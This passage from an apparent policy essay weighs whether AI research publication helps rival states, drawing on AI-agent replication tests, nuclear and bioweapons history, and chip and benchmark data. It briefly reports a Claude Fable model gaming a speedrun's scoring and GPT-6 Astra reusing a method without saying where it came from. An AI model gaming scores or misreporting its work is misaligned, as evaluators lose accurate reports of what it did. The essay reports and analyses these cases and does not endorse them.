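The comparison also makes discovery look harder than it may be. Epoch chose a method that had already worked, and research papers rarely describe the many ideas that failed. Many competent human teams might also have failed to match SDPO in one attempt, but a field can still make steady progress if enough teams try different things.

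### How much work remains after publication

Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning where the idea came from. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but dropped it after several disappointing experiments. Both still fell short of the original result.

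We can't credit all of Astra's improvement to the paper, because Astra is also a more capable model than Sol. Epoch's other follow-up avoids this problem by giving the full text of the paper to Fable 5, which had failed without it. Fable 5 still did not match the published score, even with instructions for what to build.

Besides having the idea, these agents had to turn a description into working code, choose settings, and judge whether a bad result meant that the method was wrong or that they had made a mistake. Fable 5.1 seems to have misjudged this, since it abandoned a method that works. Such judgement is tacit knowledge, and its importance here suggests that releasing code may help followers considerably more than releasing a paper. Astra searched the code it had been given for "SDPO", apparently hoping to find an existing implementation.

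According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, researchers from Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, which is less than a full paper but more than a general goal. The agents ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, additional credit for chips, and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

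They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could read the literature, set up the machines and run hundreds of experiments, but they were poor at deciding which idea deserved a week of computing and at recognising when an approach had failed. Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000, so money was not the obstacle. Knowing which question a rival was working on evidently did not make up for their poor judgement.

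Agents do better when the goal is easy to measure. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that most evidence of rapid progress comes from tasks where success is easy to verify. In one such task, a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, a Claude Fable model beat the record partly by introducing a new technique. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that the model also gamed the scoring. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small changes to the existing solution.

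Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar contest in which agents without internet access tried to speed up the training of a model. No agent produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled ones already in the literature. Some models still did far better than others because they chose experiments well, carried them out carefully and made sense of noisy results. All of them could draw on many published ideas, so the differences came mostly from absorptive capacity.

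### Why an AI agent is a poor substitute for a rival laboratory

Epoch's test probably overstates how much a capable rival, such as a leading Chinese developer, would lose if American companies stopped publishing. The agents in the test worked in isolation, whereas a real laboratory can put many people on a problem for months, hire someone who has worked on a similar method, build on its own unpublished work, and pick up hints from the models its competitors release.

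The agents also had some advantages. They had absorbed far more of the published literature than any person could read, and they could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing at once. A poor state with a few inexperienced researchers might do worse than the agents did, with or without the paper.

Such a state could also use the agents itself. This may be the most direct lesson of these tests for states that are far behind, because an agent that could reliably turn a paper into a working system would partly make up for a lack of skilled staff. The agents in these studies could not do that, which is some reassurance for now. But Owen and Bye expect agents to improve, noting that recent models already do far better than models from a year earlier would have. If agents become good at implementing published methods before they become good at inventing their own, publication will help weak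 developers more than it does today.

These tests covered only a few methods and models, and their results might change with a different paper or a longer deadline. A test of human researchers working from public sources would more closely resemble a rival state's programme. American weapons scientists tried roughly this in the 1960s with the Nth Country Experiment on designing a nuclear bomb.

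## The record of nuclear and biological weapons programmes

Governments have spent more than 80 years building weapons that other governments wanted to deny them, so the history of nuclear and biological weapons bears on both disputes. It includes strong and weak states that broke treaties, and scientists who kept their results secret to slow an enemy. The cases are few, and historians know least about the most secret programmes.

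### A superpower that broke its own treaty

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and within a few years the United States had destroyed its stockpile. According to Leitenberg's written testimony for the US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971. A few months later the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, making or keeping such weapons, and became one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that look after its official documents. The Soviet programme was in breach of the treaty from the day it took effect in March 1975.

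The Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 research and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how its institutes worked under cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and a supposedly civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven plants could make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war with the United States seemed likely. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

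The cover held until October 1989, when the director of a major research institute defected to Britain. The United States and Britain protested the next year. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2013), a Biopreparat official brought the draft reply to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, who said he knew none of it was true.

Exposure of the Soviet programme changed little. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to shut it down. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and agreed to let foreigners into the military laboratories, but Russian negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

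The Biological Weapons Convention provided no way to detect violations. Britain's draft had included inspections and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty includes inspections and limits on research, but like the convention, it would let two leading powers decide how strictly the rules applied to themselves.

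The Soviet Union was a leading power, but it lagged in the relevant science. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes Soviet biology around 1970 as inferior, and argues that biologists promoted military uses partly to bring genetic engineering into the country. Leitenberg adds that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the earlier American programme. The Soviet Union therefore resembled the dangerous laggard in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, with ample means and a hated rival ahead of it. However, it sped up its programme even though that rival, the United States, had left the race.

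Soviet leaders may not have believed that the United States had stopped its biological weapons programme. American agencies had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence, and after November 1969 a double agent passed on messages that a secret programme was continuing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, this disinformation may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that it did not affect the decision to cheat.

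Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to domestic politics. A small group of senior scientists, military officers and defence-industry officials kept it going, and military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev. The strategic benefit was modest, since the delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. Race models, which treat each state as a single player weighing costs and benefits, would not easily explain such a large breach for a modest benefit.

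### Weaker states that tried

Iraq, Libya and North Korea all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then worked secretly on nuclear weapons. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s but missed the hidden programme, which came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iraq had still not made enough material for a single bomb, according to Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). The country had been unusually successful at buying equipment, but its staff needed time to learn how to run it.

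Libya bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It never came close to building a weapon and gave up the programme in December 2003, after years of sanctions and secret talks with the United States and Britain.

Both programmes suffered from the way Saddam Hussein and Muammar al-Gaddafi governed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that frightened scientists and officials gave the two rulers unrealistic timetables and progress reports, according to a summary of her study by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. Dictators may therefore struggle to find out that a reckless project is failing, even if they can easily order one.

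North Korea is the best example for people who fear states far behind the leaders. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and by 1992 inspectors had found that its account of its plutonium did not match the evidence. A deal with the United States froze its reactor in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following year and tested a bomb in 2006. A poor, isolated country had succeeded despite exposure and heavy pressure, but 61 years after the United States and with technology that several states had mastered long before.

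### A leader that accepted a risk for everyone

No agreement prohibited the United States from testing the first atomic bomb. The test is still relevant to the dispute over who poses the larger risk, because some of the scientists had wondered whether such an explosion could extinguish all life. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that it might set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that leading physicists thought this implausible, and that detailed calculations from well-established knowledge supported them. The United States went ahead with the test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945.

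By then Germany, whose research had prompted the American project, had surrendered. The United States was still at war with Japan, but no competitor was close to a bomb. Fear of losing a race may have led to the project, but it can't explain why the test went ahead that summer.

Trinity is a weak example of recklessness, though, because the physicists took the danger seriously, calculated it and found a convincing reason to dismiss it. It is more worrying that a small, secret group made the judgement for everyone and that outsiders could not check its work. If AI developers had to judge a similar danger, they would lack a mature theory like the one that reassured the physicists.

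### Which cheats succeeded, and which ones we know about

The four programmes that broke treaties differ greatly in size and in how they ended.

| Programme | Scale | Concealment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 40 to 50 facilities | About 14 years in breach before the first major defection | Large stockpiles; military laboratories never opened |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | Several large sites and thousands of staff | Hidden from inspectors until 1991 | No bomb; inspectors dismantled the programme |
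| Libyan nuclear weapons | Small, with mostly imported equipment | Not public until 2003 | No bomb; Libya gave up the programme |
| North Korean nuclear weapons | One small reactor and a plant to extract plutonium at first | Under suspicion by 1992 | Bomb test in 2006, then a growing arsenal |

Military weakness made it easier to stop Iraq and Libya. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the victors of the Gulf War could force Iraq to accept inspections. No country could do either to the Soviet Union, even with a defector's evidence. North Korea fell in between, since its artillery threatened Seoul and China did not want the regime to collapse.

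A list like this cannot show who cheats most often, because it includes only cheats who were exposed. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that American intelligence followed South Africa's small secret bomb programme in reasonable detail, but most of what outsiders know about the much larger Soviet biological programme comes from people who had worked in it. Zilinskas writes that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the top leadership made decisions, and that the officers who ran the programme have never admitted its purpose. If the programme's scientists had kept quiet and the Soviet Union had survived, it might still appear to be upholding the treaty.

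Counting only exposed cases could badly mislead us about which states cheat more. Suppose, as a made-up example, that outsiders expose 80 per cent of cheating by weak states and 30 per cent by strong ones. If they have exposed eight cases of cheating by weak states and three by strong ones, the real number is about ten for each group. The true rates are unknown, and the gap between them could be smaller, because strong states attract more spies and employ more people who might defect.

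The number of states in each group matters too. More than 180 countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, so even if ten of them had run secret weapons programmes, that would be only about one in 18. One of the two Cold War superpowers broke the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale. Two states are too few to give a reliable rate, but the record gives no reason to presume that a leading power will comply with its treaties.

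The count excludes some states that built nuclear weapons in secret, because they had made no promise to forgo them. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons. If refusing to sign counts as defiance, weaker states look much worse.

### When physicists stopped publishing

Attempts to slow a rival through secrecy go back to the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers an atomic bomb. Early in 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues to keep their results from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who ran a leading laboratory in Paris, refused, so voluntary silence from others was of little use. That spring his team published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible, and within days German scientists had alerted their government to the military potential.

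By 1940 most physicists in the United States and Britain had agreed not to publish sensitive research. A committee organised by the physicist Gregory Breit reviewed papers submitted to American journals. The journals recorded when each sensitive paper arrived and held it until after the war, so that its authors would still get credit for the discovery. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend that AI laboratories similarly store findings in private, time-stamped repositories. This could ease Bostrom's worry that secrecy drives away researchers who want recognition. A laboratory could also publish a withheld result later, whereas it cannot withdraw one that has spread.

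The most famous withheld result concerned graphite. The kind of nuclear reactor both sides wanted needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. In 1940 Enrico Fermi, in New York, found that sufficiently pure graphite would do, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite the following year and got a discouraging result, probably because the sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from a Norwegian plant that the Allies attacked repeatedly. The project never produced a working reactor.

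Historians such as Mark Walker dispute the claim, made in some popular accounts, that Germany failed to build a bomb because Fermi's result was kept secret. German army officials learned that purer graphite might work, but they thought purifying it would cost too much and expected to have enough heavy water. In 1942 the army also decided that nuclear weapons would not come in time to affect the war, so it never paid for the huge industrial effort that a bomb required. Fermi's result might have made the graphite route look cheaper, but it would not have given Germany the necessary factories or led the army to build them.

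Stopping publication can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. If the leading AI laboratories suddenly stopped publishing on one subject, their rivals could draw a similar conclusion.

### What the Soviet Union gained from spies and an official history

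In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had organised the atomic project and which routes to the bomb it had taken. Soviet scientists already had better information, because Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb.

The Soviet team copied the American design because that seemed safer than relying on its own. The work still took four years, slightly longer than the American project. MacKenzie's chronology shows that later programmes took at least as long, even though they had access to more information.

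| Country | Start | First test | Years | Main help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British research and scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen description of the bomb; the Smyth Report |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Scientists who had worked on making nuclear material |
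| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |

The comparison is rough because the United States spent far more than most of its followers could, the Soviet Union was recovering from a devastating war, and the later programmes were not hurried by a world war. Still, the table is evidence against the idea that a country can catch up quickly once another has succeeded.

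Yuli Khariton, who led Soviet bomb design, later said that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work. Soviet scientists had to repeat the calculations and tests themselves. But Khariton had an interest in defending his team's reputation, and repeating a test is easier for someone who knows how it should come out. MacKenzie notes that the stolen data and the Smyth Report gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

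The historian David Holloway thinks espionage mattered more. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he estimates that without spying the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, about two or three years later than it did. Such a delay would be long in today's AI race, where China is only months behind the United States.

The benefit depended on what was holding the project up. A country can work on the design and the nuclear material at the same time, so roughly:

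time to first bomb = the longer of (time to finish the design, time to make the material)

The first Soviet reactor for making plutonium started only in 1948. Even if the bomb design had been ready two years earlier, the scientists would still have had to wait for the plutonium. Information about how to produce plutonium could therefore save more time than a better bomb design. AI papers that show how to use fewer scarce chips may be valuable for the same reason.

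The Soviet Union caught up faster on the hydrogen bomb than on the atomic bomb. MacKenzie's chronology dates the first Soviet thermonuclear test to 1953, a year after the American one, although the device was less powerful and a full-scale hydrogen bomb followed in 1955. The country already had its own factories and experienced designers. Part of the four-year delay before its first atomic test in 1949 had come from building up that capacity, which a follower has to do only once.

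In 1979 the American government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The attempt eventually failed, and MacKenzie writes that it drew attention to the article and made some of its guesses look officially confirmed. A student looking for more information then found a secret technical report that officials had mistakenly placed on open library shelves at Los Alamos.

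### Three physicists and a library

The Nth Country Experiment tested how much a lagging state could learn from published work. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, one of the two American centres for designing nuclear weapons, asked newly qualified physicists to design a bomb without any classified information. The "Nth country" was whichever country might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the project using government records.

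Three people took part, and they worked until 1967. The laboratory isolated them from its weapons designers. Its overseers communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. At the end, experts judged that the design would have worked, with an explosion about as large as the one at Hiroshima.

The physicists put in about three person-years of work in total, whereas Los Alamos had employed about 3,000 technical staff by 1945. Much of that difference came from what others had published since then. It also helped that the physicists knew a bomb was possible, which no censor could have concealed.

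The Nth Country Experiment is strong evidence that secrecy could not keep the basic design of a bomb from a competent state for long. It is weaker evidence about poor countries than its name suggests. James Frank, who edited the final report, doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, because these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs in their field. They also had Livermore's computers for their calculations.

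More importantly, nobody had to build anything. The report estimated that a country would need about $60 million for facilities to produce the nuclear material, and then about $10 million a year and several hundred staff to run them. Designing the bomb cost far less, since it took only three salaries and a library, and publication had lowered that cost further.

### Skill that does not travel on paper

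In the best-known explanation of why copying took so long, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that bomb-making depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They based their 1995 article, which MacKenzie later included in *Knowing Machines*, on interviews with American weapons designers and the history of each programme.

Los Alamos had to solve a long series of engineering problems that were not apparent from the physics and that its founders did not expect. J. Robert Oppenheimer, its first director, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the design work would be too easy once the fissile material was available.

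Britain is an even better test, because more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. But none of them had seen every part of the project, and they could know what a component should look like without knowing how to make it. In 1944 planners expected the whole British atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, with more than 1,000 of them working on the weapon.

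American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a complete, tested bomb design. Pakistan's engineers still needed several years to master an important part of it. One official compared the design to a recipe, which does not guarantee a good first cake.

Other evidence counts against the strongest form of the argument. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country's first nuclear test succeeded, even when the country had never worked with an experienced team. Livermore, which had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, failed in its first two tests in 1953 despite being in the United States. Capable people can evidently recreate the missing skill, and an ambitious new design may be harder for them than an old one. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that somebody willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

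They conclude that if experienced designers retired without training successors after disarmament, much of their skill would disappear, and a country that wanted the bomb again would have to relearn it. A long halt in AI development might erode skills in the same way. But saved code and model weights would remain, so a country resuming AI development would probably have a much easier start than one resuming bomb-making.

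### Why biological weapons programmes disappointed their makers

Although biological weapons need no rare material like plutonium, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that they have been hard to make, even for programmes with the right information and experts. Success also depended on how managers organised the work and whether specialists could learn from each other. In a later book with the same title, Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) finds that programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent.

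Secrecy added to the programmes' difficulties. A covert project has to keep its teams apart, so people who could solve each other's problems may never meet. Eden and colleagues recount that rigid central planning and political interference in the Soviet Union led staff to follow approved procedures and sometimes to fake results. The American programme suffered from repeated reorganisations and low priority. Ouagrham-Gormley finds similar obstacles in South Africa's programme and in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

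The Soviet record fits this argument up to a point. The programme's expansion in the 1970s was supposed to use genetic engineering, but Leitenberg reports that the stockpiles still consisted of unmodified strains in 1990. Although the programme fell short of its own aims, it made hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria and was extremely dangerous. A clumsy AI programme could also cause a disaster without matching the best systems.

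Leitenberg writes that the Soviet programme benefited from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the wartime American programme. The US Defense Department also published technical details of its weapons in reports from 1962 and 1972, which the Soviet Union apparently acquired and copied. This is some of the clearest evidence that openness can help a rogue programme. The Soviet programme had dozens of institutes that could use what they read, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about absorptive capacity.

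Researchers disagree about whether these barriers will last. In a podcast described by George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley argued that new technologies, including AI, create problems that require new kinds of expertise. AI models have improved a great deal since then. *Notes on "Barriers to Bioweapons"*, an online commentary, objects to the book's opposition to publication restrictions and its optimism that progress in biotechnology will not weaken the barriers. Eden raises a similar question about easier gene-editing methods. Past failures are good evidence about what the old tools required, but they can't settle what someone could do with much better tools.

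### Has copying become harder?

Many scholars of international relations have assumed that a rising state enjoys an "advantage of backwardness", meaning that it can use research the leaders have already paid for. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this advantage has largely disappeared for advanced weapons. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to match American fighter jets, despite globalisation and cyber espionage.

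They attribute this to the growing complexity of weapons. A modern fighter combines so many demanding components that an imitator needs much of the inventor's industrial base and experience before it can use stolen plans. In a related article for War on the Rocks, they quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

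The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) raises two objections to Gilli and Gilli. First, they say little about the arms trade, which lets a country buy what it cannot copy. Second, if technical barriers were high enough, governments would have little need for treaties against the spread of weapons. Part of China's difficulty with jets may therefore come from export controls and patents rather than from the complexity of the technology.

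AI research has some of the complexity that Gilli and Gilli describe, especially in the largest training runs. But anyone with a computer can copy a finished model perfectly, whereas an air force that steals the plans for a fighter jet must still build each one with great precision.

### Making an enemy's weapons safer

A leading power worried about a rival's carelessness might want to share some knowledge with it. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines when the United States has helped rivals to prevent nuclear accidents and unauthorised launches. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union learn about permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. They did so because they judged that an accidental Soviet launch would endanger Americans too.

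Ding argues that political willingness is not always enough for countries to share safety methods. A government can convey a simple idea in a speech or a paper, but a complex safety system involves tacit knowledge, so specialists from both countries have to work together. They need to trust each other, and each side has to worry that its experts will reveal information about its weapons. American and Russian laboratories managed this in the 1990s, when they cooperated to secure Russia's nuclear material. Similar contacts with China broke down later in the decade amid accusations of spying.

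Cooperation on nuclear security remains fragile. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has derailed official cooperation between the United States and China, which opened a joint training centre near Beijing only ten years ago. Experts from the two countries still meet, most recently in July.

For AI, this suggests that publishing safety research may not be enough to make a rival careful. Its engineers might need help to apply the research, and if both governments were willing to allow that only once a crisis had begun, the engineers would have had no chance to build trust. AI safety methods may also be harder to share without strengthening a rival's military. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the explosion bigger.

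### A stolen model works at once

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on theft. Soviet scientists still had four years of work to do after receiving Fuchs's description of the bomb, whereas a thief can use stolen model weights as soon as they are loaded onto suitable chips. *Learning to Build the Bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge, which covers anything that can be stored and copied in documents or computer files. Weights fit that definition, even though nobody can read them as instructions, and someone can run the finished model without the tacit skill its developers needed to train it.

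Stealing model weights is more like stealing a finished warhead, except that the thief can make unlimited copies and the owner may never notice the theft. The historical evidence about tacit knowledge is therefore almost no reassurance about stolen weights. It is much more relevant to papers and code, which a follower still has to turn into a working system.

A leader's ability to make the next model is also hard to steal, because it depends on tacit knowledge. A thief who cannot train models gets one generation of capability and then falls behind again. This limit may weaken as models do more AI research, because a sufficiently capable stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb, could help the thief design a better one.

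The need for chips may slow the spread of AI, much as the need for plutonium and enriched uranium has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists these materials first among the many things a nuclear programme needs. The two fields are only partly alike, but in both a follower may have the necessary ideas and still lack the physical means to use them.

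| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is scarce | Few states have the plants to make it | Few companies can make the most advanced kinds |
| Amount needed | Physics sets a minimum | Falls as algorithms improve |
| Civilian demand | Small for weapons-grade material | Enormous |
| After use | The explosion consumes it | The same chips can train another model |
| Sign of success | A test that distant instruments can detect | No physical signal |

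The amount of plutonium or computing power needed matters most for open research. A better bomb design can save some plutonium, but no published paper will let a country build a bomb from a negligible amount. No one has found a similar minimum for the computing power that AI algorithms need. Inspectors who counted chips would therefore have to keep lowering their threshold as algorithms improved, whereas nuclear inspectors can use the same estimate of how much material makes a bomb for decades.

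## Measurements of who has the means and how far behind the others are

Customs records, company accounts and satellite images give a rough idea of where AI chips are, though no inspectors track them yet. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18 per cent or so is in other countries.

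The American share was 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to yearly Epoch AI figures reproduced in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. China received about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average.

Those figures are based on where chips are located. China's share is even smaller when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. It puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 per cent.

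The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's computing power. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which American rules generally allowed when Epoch AI made the estimate.

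ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all of China's compute, including rented chips. One researcher added up the supply and another worked backwards from what Chinese models need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though ChinaTalk is confident only that this is right to within a factor of ten. The estimate would be around 16 per cent of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), if the two figures describe roughly the same date.

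So China's share could be from about 5 to 16 per cent, and on each of these central estimates the United States has at least four times as much. The gap will probably not close soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Goldman Sachs forecast that the five big American cloud companies would spend $764 billion on infrastructure this year, against $102 billion for the main Chinese ones (cited in Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*).

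### What one large data centre can train

For a single training run, the number of chips a developer can use together matters more than the national total. The largest AI system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The cost and power needs of leading systems had been doubling every year. Colossus's successor, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had reached an estimated 946 megawatts by September 2026.

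China's Horinger data centre, in Inner Mongolia, runs on Huawei's own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. It has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power but uses nearly a fifth as much electricity, so Huawei's chips do roughly 40 per cent as much work per watt.

Horinger is nonetheless big enough, in theory, for a frontier training run. It could perform 10^26 operations in about two to six weeks, depending on the numerical precision and how fully the chips were used. Colossus 2 would need one to three days. Both countries can therefore train very large models, but American developers can make many more attempts, run more experiments beforehand and serve more users afterwards.

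### How many states could train a frontier model

Only the United States and China have trained models near the frontier recently. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, shows that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models. By Epoch AI's measure, the best models have been American since at least 2023.

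Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a Croatian article about an Oxford University analysis, reports that 33 countries have data centres suited to AI and 24 have chips suited to training advanced models. Few of those 24 are likely to have enough of these chips in one place and under their own control to train such a model.

A newcomer would need roughly 12,000 to 35,000 H100s running for 100 days to perform 10^26 operations. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16, the chips would cost between $400 million and $1.1 billion. They would draw 18 to 53 megawatts if each used as much power as those in Colossus. These figures cover only one successful run. A real programme would cost much more because failed attempts and experiments come first, but dozens of governments could still find the money.

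North Korea could perhaps find the money too, since it has stolen billions of dollars through hacking. Buying the chips would be harder. It cannot make them, because the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and American export controls already apply to North Korea. But smugglers get around the controls, and one run would need only 2 to 5 per cent as many chips as they seem to have taken into China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the researcher Lennart Heim also points out that customers can use AI chips remotely in another country, so nobody needs to have them at home.

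North Korea would then need engineers who had trained large models before, and somewhere to hide the work. Horinger's first building used 42 megawatts, within the range calculated above, and Epoch AI could tell from satellite images of its cooling fans that it was running by June 2025. A secret project of that size would have to disguise its building from satellites or rent chips from a company that did little to check its customers. These obstacles could be overcome, but they make North Korea a very unlikely place for the first dangerous frontier model.

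A state far behind the leaders can get much further by downloading a model than by training its own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with open weights, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A state that funds itself through hacking would find that useful. Considering means alone, then, the United States and China are the only serious candidates to build a dangerous new system in the near future. States far behind them are dangerous mainly because of what they could do with models that others release.

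### How benchmarks become one scale

China clearly has the means to follow the leader, so the next step is to measure how closely it follows. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Averaging the scores would be misleading because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models are tested on all of them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Ho and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

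expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Each benchmark also has a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results at once. Two models can then be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models were run on both benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

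The curve also explains why a gap in percentage points can mislead. Take two models eight ECI points apart and benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, chosen for illustration:

| Benchmark difficulty | Model at 150 | Model at 142 | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (easy for both) | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 140 | 73% | 55% | 18 points |
| 180 (hard for both) | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

The same difference in capability can look large on one test and trivial on another, which is a reason to be wary of single-test comparisons. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) describes a widely reported finding from Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese model was only 3 per cent behind the best American one on the LiveBench test in September, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. Chinese models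 may have caught up a good deal, but a gap also shrinks when a test has too few hard questions to separate the best models.

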